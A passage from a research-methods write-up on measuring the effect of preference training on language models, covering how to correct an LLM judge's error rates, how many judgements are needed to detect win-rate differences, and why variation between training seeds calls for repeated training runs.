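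People should also grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) hid the models' identities in this way and measured how often two raters agreed about the same pair. Human grades also allow a correction. If the judge flags a fraction $s$ of the bad answers and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the good ones, then a true bad share $q$ appears as

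$$q_{\text{judge}}=s\,q+f\,(1-q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{q_{\text{judge}}-f}{s-f}$$

With $s=90\%$ and $f=5\%$, if the true share of bad answers falls from 20% to 3%, the measured share falls from 22% to 7.6%. The researcher should estimate $s$ and $f$ separately before and after preference training, because the judge may miss polished bad answers more often than clumsy ones.

### How many judgements

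To compare two win rates near 50%, the number of independent judgements per arm is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\times 2\times 0.25}{\Delta^2}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, 5 points. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, known as the test's power. The $\beta$ in $z_\beta$ is unrelated to the DPO penalty. The variance of one win-or-lose judgement is 0.25 when the win rate is near 50%.

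Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 1,570 judgements, and detecting 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 6,280. Comparing eight mixtures in the grid with the $p=0$ model also gives eight chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by eight to correct for this raises the number needed for a 5-point difference from 1,570 to about 2,560. If the judge picks the wrong answer at random in 10% of comparisons, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 4, which by itself raises the number from 1,570 to about 2,450.

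The judgements have to be independent, but judgements of five answers to the same prompt are related because the answers share the prompt's difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The simplest solution is to judge one answer to each of 1,570 prompts.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. If their results correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the variance of the difference halves, and about 785 prompts are enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a formula for paired comparisons on real benchmark results and got a power of 80 to 83%, against a target of 80%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that pairing questions and averaging several answers to each lowers the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval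 from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Why sampling again does not replace training again

All these calculations describe how precisely a test measures one trained model, but the question here is about a training recipe. The same recipe gives a different model when the random seed changes, for instance because the seed sets the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. More questions would only have confirmed that the second model was worse. Feng and Yang's 20 sampling seeds for the sonnets don't measure variation between training runs either, since they all used one checkpoint.

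The table shows the standard error, in points, of the difference between two arms for a large and a small standard deviation between training runs. The values apply when each run's model answers its own set of prompts. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points.

| Training runs per arm | Judgements per run | Runs vary by 4.4 points | Runs vary by 0.5 points |
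|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 314 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 13 | 1,570 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

If training runs vary by 4.4 points, 100,000 judgements of one model per arm give a hardly more accurate result than 1,570. Spreading the same 1,570 judgements over five runs halves the error.

Published figures for this variation differ widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs of one preference method both scored 57.2%. Two runs of another scored 47.8% and 50.3%, and differed by 6.5 points on one group of questions. Liu and colleagues found 1.2 to 2.3 points for SFT followed by DPO, and up to 7.6 points for sequences that included GRPO.

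Some of these figures leave out part of the variation. The two *CaveBench* runs of each method started from the same fine-tuned model, so they don't measure variation in SFT. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own repeated runs. This test should repeat every stage with each new seed, as Liu and colleagues did. Each repeat should also draw a new random set of prompts for GPT-2's answers, because the choice of bad examples can matter as much as their number.

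The gain from preference training is easier to measure than the difference between two SFT mixtures, because each fine-tuned model can be compared with itself before and after preference training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) subtracted the SFT score from the DPO score for each of five seeds, and the gain was much larger than its variation across seeds.

With all its controls, the design takes 47 training runs per seed, or 611 for 13 seeds. That is fewer than the roughly 720 that Misra and colleagues ran with a 1-billion-parameter student. A pilot with five seeds at $p=0$ and $p=20\%$ would give a rough estimate of how many seeds the rest needs. If the full grid is too expensive, a researcher could keep only the replacement arm with fixed pairs at 0, 20 and 80%, which takes six runs per seed, or 78 for 13 seeds.
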